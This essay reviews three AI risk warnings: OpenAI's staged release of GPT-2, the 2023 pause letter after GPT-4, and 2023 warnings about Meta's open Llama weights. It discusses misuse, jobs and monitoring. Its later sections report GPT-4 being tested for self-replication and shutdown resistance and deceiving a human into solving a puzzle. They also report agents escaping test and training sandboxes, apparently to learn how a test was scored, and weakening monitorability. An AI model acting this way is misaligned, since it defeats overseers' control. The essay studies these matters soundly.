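Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, reviewed the warning in 2024, when he worked at Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, he asked whether the four misuses had happened and answered "Absolutely", but added that they had mostly happened with much better systems released far later. He wrote that the internet "still has integrity" and that the harms he and his colleagues had seen as imminent and significant were further away than they had thought and, at least so far, less significant.

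Clark said the mistake came partly from seeing GPT-2 in terms of what would follow it. OpenAI was then starting to study how models improve as they get larger, so he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2 and "saw all the successors to it" that they could build by scaling it up. They were right about the successors, but knowing what later models will be able to do isn't enough to predict when people will misuse them or how badly. Clark thinks his field has a poor record of predicting the timing and severity of misuse.

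He also regretted the lack of experiments. OpenAI had written that people could use such models to impersonate others online, but had not tested this. It did compare synthetic news articles with real ones, which Clark thought had helped ground the discussion. A phishing experiment could have measured how many people clicked on links in GPT-2's emails and in human-written ones, and how many of GPT-2's emails a person had to discard first. The results might have shown OpenAI that the model was still too unreliable to be worth a scammer's time. By November 2019, OpenAI was saying that getting convincing messages out of a language model consistently was still hard without a lot of human supervision.

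Clark and his colleagues also misjudged who would misuse the models. They had asked "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology", but few organizations had OpenAI's skill and money. Most misuse began only after the technology became easy to use. A spammer who wanted to run GPT-2 in 2019 had to install the code and find suitable hardware, and ideally would fine-tune the model as well. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a spammer only had to type a request.

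Clark is a little harsh on OpenAI here, because OpenAI did foresee this in its November 2019 report. It warned that somebody would eventually build a public interface for producing text at scale, and that easy-to-use tools let unskilled people do harm. It called this a substantial threat but said its timing was hard to predict. Seven months later, OpenAI opened its own interface, which became the first of this kind to attract hundreds of misusers.

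### Mass low-quality content

Clark thought that producing low-grade content to make money online, a use OpenAI had not listed, was probably the most disruptive use of language models by 2024. The people who do this need not want to deceive or hurt anybody. Websites pay for views and streaming services pay for plays, so when content costs almost nothing to make, publishing huge amounts of it can be profitable even if each item earns very little.

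Music shows how far this can go, although the models that generate it are different from the ones OpenAI warned about. Deezer, a French streaming service, has been detecting AI-generated tracks since the beginning of 2025. It received about 10,000 a day at first and 75,000 a day by April 2026, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). By October the figure was nearly 90,000, and on peak days more than half of all new tracks were AI-generated, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), written for the company.

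Few people listen to AI-generated tracks. They account for only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that uploaders inflated play counts to collect royalties. If the 85% still holds, genuine listening to AI-generated music is about 0.15 to 0.45% of all Deezer streams. Data from the research company Luminate also show no lasting rise in listening to match the rise in uploads, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

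But many people do come across such music without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a large library is enough to count towards the 57%. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits from figures that make the problem look widespread.

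These figures bear on Jeremy Howard's 2019 prediction that machine-written prose would drown out everyone else and be impossible to filter. In music, AI has come close to filling the upload queue, but it has not drowned out human musicians. Deezer has filtered much of it, keeping more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Music is easier to police than the open web because every track on Deezer passes through one company, which can test it before recommending it.

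Fraudulent plays still harm musicians, who lose money whenever the platform fails to catch them, and the platform has to pay for detection. Wendel also cites a forecast by CISAC, an international body that represents authors' and composers' societies, that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. Unlike OpenAI's warning, the forecast gives a date and a figure, but because it says only "at risk", CISAC might still defend it if musicians lose much less.

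### Did withholding GPT-2 provoke copies?

Clark came to believe that the slow release had backfired. He suspected it had made people keener to build and publish similar models, and that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply released GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong". His examples were the Brown University students' OpenGPT-2, Salesforce's CTRL, and Grover.

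The students' account supports him. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they set out to replicate the full model because OpenAI had not released it.

The other two examples fit less well. Grover's developers held back its larger versions, so they were following OpenAI's example, not protesting against it. Salesforce did publish CTRL, but it included an analysis of the model's effects on society, and its decision drew on a review process that the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, was developing. Leahy's case is mixed evidence, since he built a replica but others persuaded him to keep it private.

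Clark is therefore probably right about one of the three replicas he named. In any case, the number of replicas is a poor measure of whether the policy failed. If OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 in February, there might have been no replicas, but everyone would have had the original nine months earlier.

### From $50,000 to $250

Clark's last argument was that "you cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in five years. He cited a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and roughly calculated that training it in 2024 would cost $250, thanks to cheaper computing and better algorithms. He doubled both figures to be conservative, which did not change the 200-fold drop.

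A 200-fold fall in cost over five years is a factor of about 2.9 each year, or a halving every eight months. At that rate, someone with $5,000 could have trained GPT-2 a little over two years after OpenAI did, and someone with $500 a little over two years after that. Any policy that relies on the expense of training to keep a model of a given ability out of people's hands will therefore fail within a few years.

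(Some people quote an even lower price. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, wrote that one could train a "GPT-2 class" model for around $20. That figure matches a recipe by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for the 124-million-parameter version, which Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, had described a few days earlier. OpenAI had published that version on the first day.)

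Withholding a model can still be useful, even if training costs fall as fast as Clark's figures suggest. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would still cost $500,000 to reproduce five years later, which is too much for most criminals. A delay can also help if others use the time to build defences. Money is not the only obstacle either, since Leahy had plenty of computing power but still produced a much weaker model. But Clark's figures do show that withholding a model only delays others from reproducing it, as OpenAI said in 2019. By 2024, the cost of training GPT-2 hardly mattered to spammers, because better models were available for free.

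Clark came away from GPT-2 fearing that governments would never give back powers they were granted because of a mistimed forecast. For that reason, by 2024 he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development or to make large open models harder to release. He still supported one of the original post's recommendations, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

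### A premature warning or a sensible precaution?

The GPT-2 warning was right about the kinds of misuse, but it came far too early and was probably too pessimistic about their severity. All four misuses occurred later, with more capable models. Clark's review largely supports reading the warning as premature, but that reading gives OpenAI slightly too much credit. Spam, phishing, impersonation and fake news all existed before 2019, and it took little foresight to predict that the people behind them would use a program that writes. Predicting how much worse the program would make things was much harder, and OpenAI gave no estimate. By Clark's account, OpenAI's staff privately expected more harm than had occurred by 2024. The Russian campaign of 2026 did more damage than most of the earlier ones, but much of its success came from human work.

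The decision may also have been a sensible precaution even if serious misuse was unlikely. OpenAI now describes it roughly this way in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power because it then expected the most dangerous AI to arrive in a sudden jump. If so, laboratories could prepare only by practising on weaker systems. OpenAI now expects steadier progress and prefers to release each system and learn from how people use it.

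Delaying a model's release is worthwhile if the probability of serious misuse, multiplied by the damage it would do and the share of that damage the delay would prevent, is greater than the loss the delay causes. Delaying GPT-2 could prevent only a small share of the damage, because others could copy the model within months. But the loss was small too. Some researchers had to wait for a model that was soon out of date, and OpenAI could end the delay at any time, though it could not have taken the model back after releasing it. In February 2019 nobody had measured how likely serious misuse was or how much damage it would do, so it was reasonable to wait a few months and find out more.

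That is a good defence of withholding the weights but not of the publicity, since OpenAI could have released the model in the same stages without briefing journalists first.

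## The 2023 letter asking for a pause after GPT-4

Unlike OpenAI's 2019 warning about its own model, the second of the three warnings came mostly from people outside the leading laboratories and was about models that nobody had finished yet. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Fortune (2023).

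### What the signatories asked for

The request covered only new training runs above GPT-4's level, which very few companies could attempt. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research could continue and that companies could keep selling the systems they already had, which included GPT-4.

The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause, imposed by governments if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols had to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. This is much stricter than the precedent in the letter's footnote, an international principle that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Most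 people find the risk of driving reasonable, but nobody could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a journey will be safe.

The signatories also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large amounts of computing power, ways to mark AI-generated content, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The institute conceded in its FAQs that these measures would take longer than six months.

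The letter's best-known passage consists of questions. The signatories asked whether people should

- let machines fill the channels of information with propaganda and falsehood
- automate all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"
- develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"
- "risk loss of control of our civilization"

They added that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions.

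The letter does not describe GPT-4 as catastrophic. It gives no date or probability for a disaster, and the word "eventually" in the third question allows for a long wait. But the signatories considered the matter urgent. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories quoted this and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

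They also wrote that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". This claim is easier to check because it described the situation at the time.

### Who signed

More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune reported on the letter on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were fake. Somebody had shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to verify names, and pranksters signed for people who had never seen it.

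The genuine signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed too. So did Connor Leahy, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as a student and now ran an AI company, and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The list of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

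The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of what any one of them believed. Gary Marcus signed, although he dismisses claims that artificial general intelligence is imminent. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, later said he signed because only large technology companies governed an increasingly powerful technology.

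Musk signed the letter, but he registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month and released its first chatbot in November. Critics therefore had some reason to suspect that he wanted a pause so he could catch up with his rivals. This is reason to doubt Musk's sincerity, but not that of the other signatories, most of whom had no AI company that would benefit from a pause.

### What OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 had found

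OpenAI had published an account of GPT-4's dangers in a technical report and a system card on the day of the release. The model was far more capable than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then spent months testing and adjusting it. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to make it misbehave. An early version gave several answers when a tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, but the released version refused. According to OpenAI, the released version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. People could still get around the refusals with carefully worded prompts, and the model still made false statements with confidence.

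The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran the test closest to the letter's last two questions, on whether GPT-4 could survive and spread on its own. The researchers connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. They then examined whether this system, given a little money and a cloud computing account, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. They found it ineffective. However, they had tested early versions and could not fine-tune them for the task, so the result may understate what a determined group could have done with the final version.

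During these tests, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a website's puzzle for it. The institute repeated the story in its FAQs as evidence of danger, without mentioning the human help GPT-4 had received, which critics later pointed out.

Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, used the system card to argue for the pause. Akhil praised the card for covering 11 kinds of risk and concluded that no single company could identify and mitigate them all. Some of the newsletter's evidence had little to do with GPT-4. Akhil also cited an AI model for discovering drugs that had produced more than 40,000 "pathogens" in about six hours, including the nerve agent VX. VX is a chemical, not a pathogen, and the model was a specialized program for designing molecules.

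So OpenAI's tests gave some support to the signatories' concerns about misuse and none to their concerns about loss of control. But the signatories wanted to pause the training of GPT-4's successors, and tests of GPT-4 could not show how dangerous those models would be.

### Objections in 2023

Some of the angriest critics were people whose work the institute had cited. The letter's footnotes begin with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others. They published a reply within days, calling the letter fearmongering and hype. They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

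The institute replied that it cared about present harms too, including discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that people could work on both. Several of its proposals, such as liability and audits, would have helped against present harms. But the critics had a point about the text, because the letter does not mention discrimination or bias, and its most memorable questions are about the future.

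The institute responded to the charge of hype by saying that AI systems already competed with people at a wide range of tasks, and that it knew of no law of nature that would stop further progress. It assumed that artificial general intelligence was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". Of the objections to the letter, the charge of hype has held up worst, and critics who thought the signatories overrated what language models would be able to do were mistaken. In 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* stated that AI systems had begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

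Other critics thought nobody could enforce a pause. Bill Gates, who did not sign, doubted that asking one particular group to stop would solve anything. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter cites, said in AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that if one company stopped, its competitors would go ahead and the less scrupulous ones would gain. He pointed out that OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google, and that people who thought OpenAI careless left to found Anthropic, which joined the same race. He concluded that somebody outside the companies would have to be able to stop them all at once.

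The institute had answered a narrower form of this objection, that other countries might catch up, by saying that six months was too short for that. It may have been right, but its answer doesn't address the objection for a company whose nearest competitor is in the same city.

The limit would also have been hard to apply. The institute suggested measuring a model's power by its training compute, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much it had used for GPT-4, so Google or Anthropic would have had to guess whether a planned model was above the limit. The letter contains a demand for verification but no method for it.

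Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised a different objection in April, saying the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, a claim that does not appear in the published letter. "We are not and won't for some time", he said. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4, so a six-month pause in 2023 might have had little effect on the company. It would have affected Google more, which announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4.

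(Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, objected in TIME magazine that the signatories were asking for too little.)

### No pause

No laboratory paused. OpenAI released a cheaper and more capable version of GPT-4 in November 2023. In September 2024 it introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 followed in 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta and several Chinese companies also released models stronger than the original GPT-4 during those years.

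Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics who signed the letter, told AIM that a six-month pause was never a realistic prospect and would not have been sufficient either. He said the signatories had proposed it "for concreteness, to get the discussion going". He considered the letter a success because it put the risks of AI on the public agenda. His account makes it harder to treat the letter as a failed forecast. It also means that some signatories asked for something they neither expected nor thought adequate, so they share the blame for readers misjudging what they believed.

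A year later, the institute's director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, reviewed the results in *The Pause Letter* (2024). He wrote that the companies had not paused and, if anything, had sped up. He was more pleased with governments. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act.

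It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. The letter more plausibly influenced the British summit and Biden's order, which both came later in 2023. ChatGPT's sudden popularity plausibly influenced them too, as did a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many leading researchers signed that May. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

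After its first request failed, the institute made a far more drastic one. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Even so, the statement had collected 134,015 signatures by late 2026, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

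### Propaganda and jobs by December 2026

One of the letter's four concerns was a flood of propaganda. AI has since increased the volume of propaganda more than its effect, since most of the AI-written campaigns that OpenAI caught found few readers.

Automation has not gone as far as the letter's question suggested. Economists usually study it by scoring each occupation for exposure, roughly the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, and then comparing what happens to workers in more and less exposed occupations. The letter cites one exposure study, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), which estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. But high exposure doesn't necessarily mean that a job will disappear, since a programmer who works twice as fast might lose her job or might get more work.

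Three studies from the second half of 2026 compare what actually happened:

| Study | Country | Young workers in exposed jobs | Wider effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | United States | Employment 19% below that of their peers | No widespread displacement |
| Banque de France | France | Permanent hiring fell more than in other jobs | No discernible fall in total headcount |
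| Statistics Canada | Canada | Hiring fell, but also in jobs with little exposure | No broad evidence of a substantial cut in hiring |

The American figure comes from Stanford economists and applies to people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. Their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they do not see it as the start of mass unemployment. The Banque de France reported its results in *Generative AI* in October. In November, the news site Head Topics described the Canadian study in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

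The American and French findings are consistent. An employer who expects AI to do a beginner's work can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, and total employment will hardly change. For example, if people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, losing 19% of them shrinks the occupation by only 1.5%.

The Canadian finding is a reason for caution about attributing the fall in youth hiring to AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates and technology companies were ending a hiring boom, and young people are usually the first to suffer when employers cut back. If youth hiring fell by, say, 15% in exposed jobs and 12% in others, AI could explain the 3-point difference, but something else probably caused most of the fall. The American and French studies do find a difference between exposed and other jobs, which is harder to explain by interest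 rates alone. But exposed jobs also differ from others in other ways. Many are in software, where the end of the hiring boom hit hardest.

AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career but not yet caused a large loss of jobs overall. The signatories asked whether people *should* automate all the jobs and didn't predict that this would happen by 2026, but a reader who took the letter to mean that mass unemployment was close would have been misled.

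### Replacement and control

Machines have not replaced humanity, but developers now discuss the third question, about minds that might outsmart people, as a practical matter. In 2023 the institute had to defend the assumption that such minds were possible. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote about looking ahead to superintelligence and choosing deliberately how capable it should become relative to people.

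The best evidence on control comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by its researchers in December 2026 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al.), examines how easily people can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Developers often use a second AI model as a monitor. It reads the agent's actions, written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. This works only as long as the actions and reasoning reveal what the agent is up to.

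According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), "alignment is not solved" and developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make oversight of these systems possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it first described the problem in May.

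In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The AI Security Institute also had an incident during its own testing.

The signatories' claim that nobody could reliably control advanced models therefore looks sound. It was easy to dismiss in 2023, when GPT-4 mostly answered questions and had just failed a test of whether it could survive on its own, but a government institute with access to unreleased models has since reached much the same conclusion. The further fear, that humanity would lose control of its civilization, has not come true. Agents that escape from a test are a serious failure by the company running it, but people could still investigate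 afterwards and change how they ran the next test.

### What the lack of a catastrophe refutes

More than three and a half years after the letter, no catastrophe has happened, and critics can fairly draw some conclusions from that. GPT-4 did not lead to disaster, though the signatories had not claimed that it would. But they chose GPT-4 as the limit, which implied that any more powerful model was too dangerous to train until new protocols existed. Developers have since trained many such models without those protocols, and the signatories' judgment looks wrong for at least the first few generations after GPT-4.

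The demand for an *immediate* pause also looks doubtful, since no catastrophe was close. The best defence of the urgency is that protocols and regulators take years to build. In 2024 Aguirre compared the companies to a driver who brakes only once the front wheels are over a cliff. The long lead time is a good argument for starting to build institutions in 2023, but a weaker one for stopping training at the same time, because six months would not have been enough to finish them.

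Defenders of the letter cannot plausibly say that it prevented a catastrophe. No laboratory carried out the pause, and Aguirre himself complained a year later that the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. Developers worked hard to make their models refuse dangerous requests, which may have prevented some harm, but OpenAI was already doing that before the letter appeared.

The uneventful years are much weaker evidence about the letter's larger fear, which was about systems that do not exist yet. The safe release of each model is good evidence about models of similar ability under similar safeguards. That evidence weakens as models gain new abilities, such as acting for hours without supervision, and as the safeguards get less reliable.

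The letter also does not meet the strict definition of a false alarm, because the signatories did not say when the harm would occur. This omission is as much a fault in the letter as a defence of it, since nobody can now check how well they understood the danger.

### Agreed limits, November 2026

The leading companies took up several of the letter's ideas in 2026. Amodei called for laboratories to coordinate on the pace of development. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed an appeal, which the Future of Life Institute described as asking for the option of a slowdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI chose this pause for itself alone, in response to that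 failure, and says it came "at a real competitive cost".

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and Brockman set out the principles that limits on how capable AI may be relative to people could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. They thought the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, an ability the British institute found to be weakening.

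The proposal resembles the 2023 letter in requiring developers to show that it is safe to go on. It is vaguer about almost everything else:

| | Letter of March 2023 | Proposal of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | GPT-4 | Not yet set |
| Duration | At least six months | Until the laboratory shows adequate safeguards |
| Who checks | Independent outside experts | Not stated |
| If a laboratory refuses | Governments impose a moratorium | Not stated |

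Altman and Brockman wrote that shared rules were needed to keep careful laboratories from falling behind. Hendrycks had given the same reason for the first letter's failure. OpenAI now wants limits, which makes it harder to dismiss a pause as something only outsiders who don't understand the technology would propose. This doesn't prove that the signatories were right to want limits in 2023, when models were much weaker.

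OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure of capability. GPT-2 had beaten earlier programs on the same measure in 2019. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a loss of about 2.3, and lower is better for both. Perplexity applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for results such as correct solutions and working code.

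Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare, as the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers test on different texts and split them into pieces differently. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of one in a hundred. If the word counts as one piece, the perplexity is 100. If another model splits the same word in two and gives each half a probability of one in ten, the whole word is just as unlikely, but the perplexity is 10.

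A bigger problem is that perplexity doesn't measure the second stage. OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. According to thezvi, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason at length, and pretraining began to improve strongly again only with GPT-5.3. If the laboratories had responded to the 2023 letter by agreeing to a lasting limit on pretraining at GPT-4's level, OpenAI could have kept to it and still made most of the progress it made by the end of 2025.

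Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He wants above all to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool, but thought that using it as the basis for a limit had drawbacks that a complete system for pacing development would need to mitigate. He too noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

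In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He compared open-weight reasoning models that had the same underlying perplexity but were released at different times. Their scores on a general capability index rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly because companies under a cap would work harder on every other way of improving their models.

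## Warnings about Meta's Llama models

OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights on its own machines, so it could change or withdraw the model if something went wrong. Meta gave up that option with its Llama models. In 2023, two US senators, several biosecurity researchers and a group of street protesters warned about the consequences. The senators expected fraud and harassment from the model that was already out, while the researchers and many of the protesters worried more about later models.

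### From the leak to Llama 3.1

Meta announced its first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later somebody leaked them, and soon anyone could download them through the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

On 6 June 2023 U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about LLaMA. They led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and were concerned about "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment" and other wrongdoing. For example, they wrote, if asked for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, LLaMA would produce it and ChatGPT would refuse. They complained that Meta seemed not to have assessed the risks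 properly, although it should have expected the model to spread.

The senators devoted a long paragraph to the benefits of open AI, including safety research and competition with the biggest companies. They then asked Zuckerberg nine questions, including whether Meta had any rules for deciding that a model should not be public. They did not ask Meta to stop publishing models. Even so, experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

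Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, this time to almost everyone. The main exception was companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which needed Meta's permission. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, saw this condition as a way to freeze out competitors.

Holly Elmore, who organized the protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September, called the releases "irreversible proliferation". In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) wrote that "Meta's frontier AI models are fundamentally unsafe" and that Meta was going to release more advanced models with more dangerous capabilities.

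Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared Elmore's fears. One commenter on her announcement objected that current models were far less dangerous than the ones AI safety researchers worried about, and wanted the protesters to base their case against Meta's policy on what future models might do. Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that later ones would be even less safe. The commenter thought this use of "unsafe" would make people like them "look like miscalibrated alarmists", and did not want to argue for safety laws in five or ten years with a record of false claims about Llama. Another commenter answered that most of the public would miss the distinction and only take away that Meta's AI work was bad. If so, that is a reason to be more careful, because the same public will later judge the warning by what Llama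 did.

Meta continued to release Llama models, including Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its largest version far exceeded some of the compute limits that campaigners had proposed, and was close to the best models of its day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that a closed model had first reached the same level only 71 days earlier.

### What a developer gives up

A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up its control over users, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and anyone can remove the safeguards. Meta's licence forbids many harmful uses, but this helps only if the licence is enforced. The AI newsletter Transformer asked Meta how it enforces the licence and got no answer. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* reports finding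 no public case in which Meta had done so. People can also trick closed models such as ChatGPT into helping with crimes, but the developers can block a trick once they discover it and ban whoever used it.

Openness has benefits for the same reasons. People can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study its inner workings. Someone who wants to restrict open models therefore has to show that they add risk, not only that criminals could use them. This marginal risk has to be measured both against a web search or a library and against the models that people can already download or use through a company's website. A model that writes convincing phishing emails adds little if criminals have three others that do it equally well.

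### Waiting for misuse after the leak

Ten days after Meta announced LLaMA, two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, proposed using the leak to test the risk of malicious use. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they noted that open models only slightly weaker than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been available for years with no documented malicious use outside a research study. LLaMA was now the most capable model anyone could download. If reports of malicious misuse were still "conspicuously absent in the next few months", they wrote, people should rethink the risk.

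Narayanan and Kapoor had reasons to expect few reports. They thought that the cost of writing lies did not hold propagandists back, and that spam might be similar. A spammer's difficulty is finding the tiny fraction of people who will fall for a scam, and a program that writes better messages does not help much with finding them. Some spammers make their messages *less* persuasive on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about personalized conversations, which can persuade people better than a single message sent to everyone.

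One objection is that misuse could be happening without anyone reporting it. They answered that people had already noticed plenty of misuse by users who meant no harm, such as students cheating on homework and authors flooding a science fiction magazine with machine-written stories. This answer is fair for spam and disinformation, which criminals have to send to many people. It is weaker for malware or for planning a crime, where the victim never sees the model's output. Nobody keeps central records of how people use a leaked model, so investigators have less evidence than they do with ChatGPT.

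The first few months went as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In their letter three months after the leak, the senators named only two troubling uses of LLaMA. Some people had used it to create profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had used it to build a chatbot called Alpaca, which they soon took down, partly because it gave false information. The senators' strongest examples of abuse involved other systems, ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. "It is easy to imagine LLaMA being adopted by spammers", they wrote, which was true but not evidence that spammers had adopted it.

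### Claims about biological weapons

The most serious claims in 2023 concerned pandemics. For *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice and colleagues (2023) had students without scientific training ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named several candidate viruses and given general advice on obtaining them. The researchers concluded that the chatbots' safety training had failed. They wanted outside experts in biological risk to test every new language model larger than GPT-3 before the public got even controlled access. They also proposed leaving certain publications out of the training data, and estimated that less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, accounted for nearly all the risk.

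Two of these researchers, Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt, then took part in a study of Llama 2. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. They put openly malicious questions to two copies of the model, one with Meta's safeguards and one without. The copy with safeguards mostly refused to answer, while the other gave some participants nearly all the key information. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of "future, more capable" models would give more people the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the safeguards were at release.

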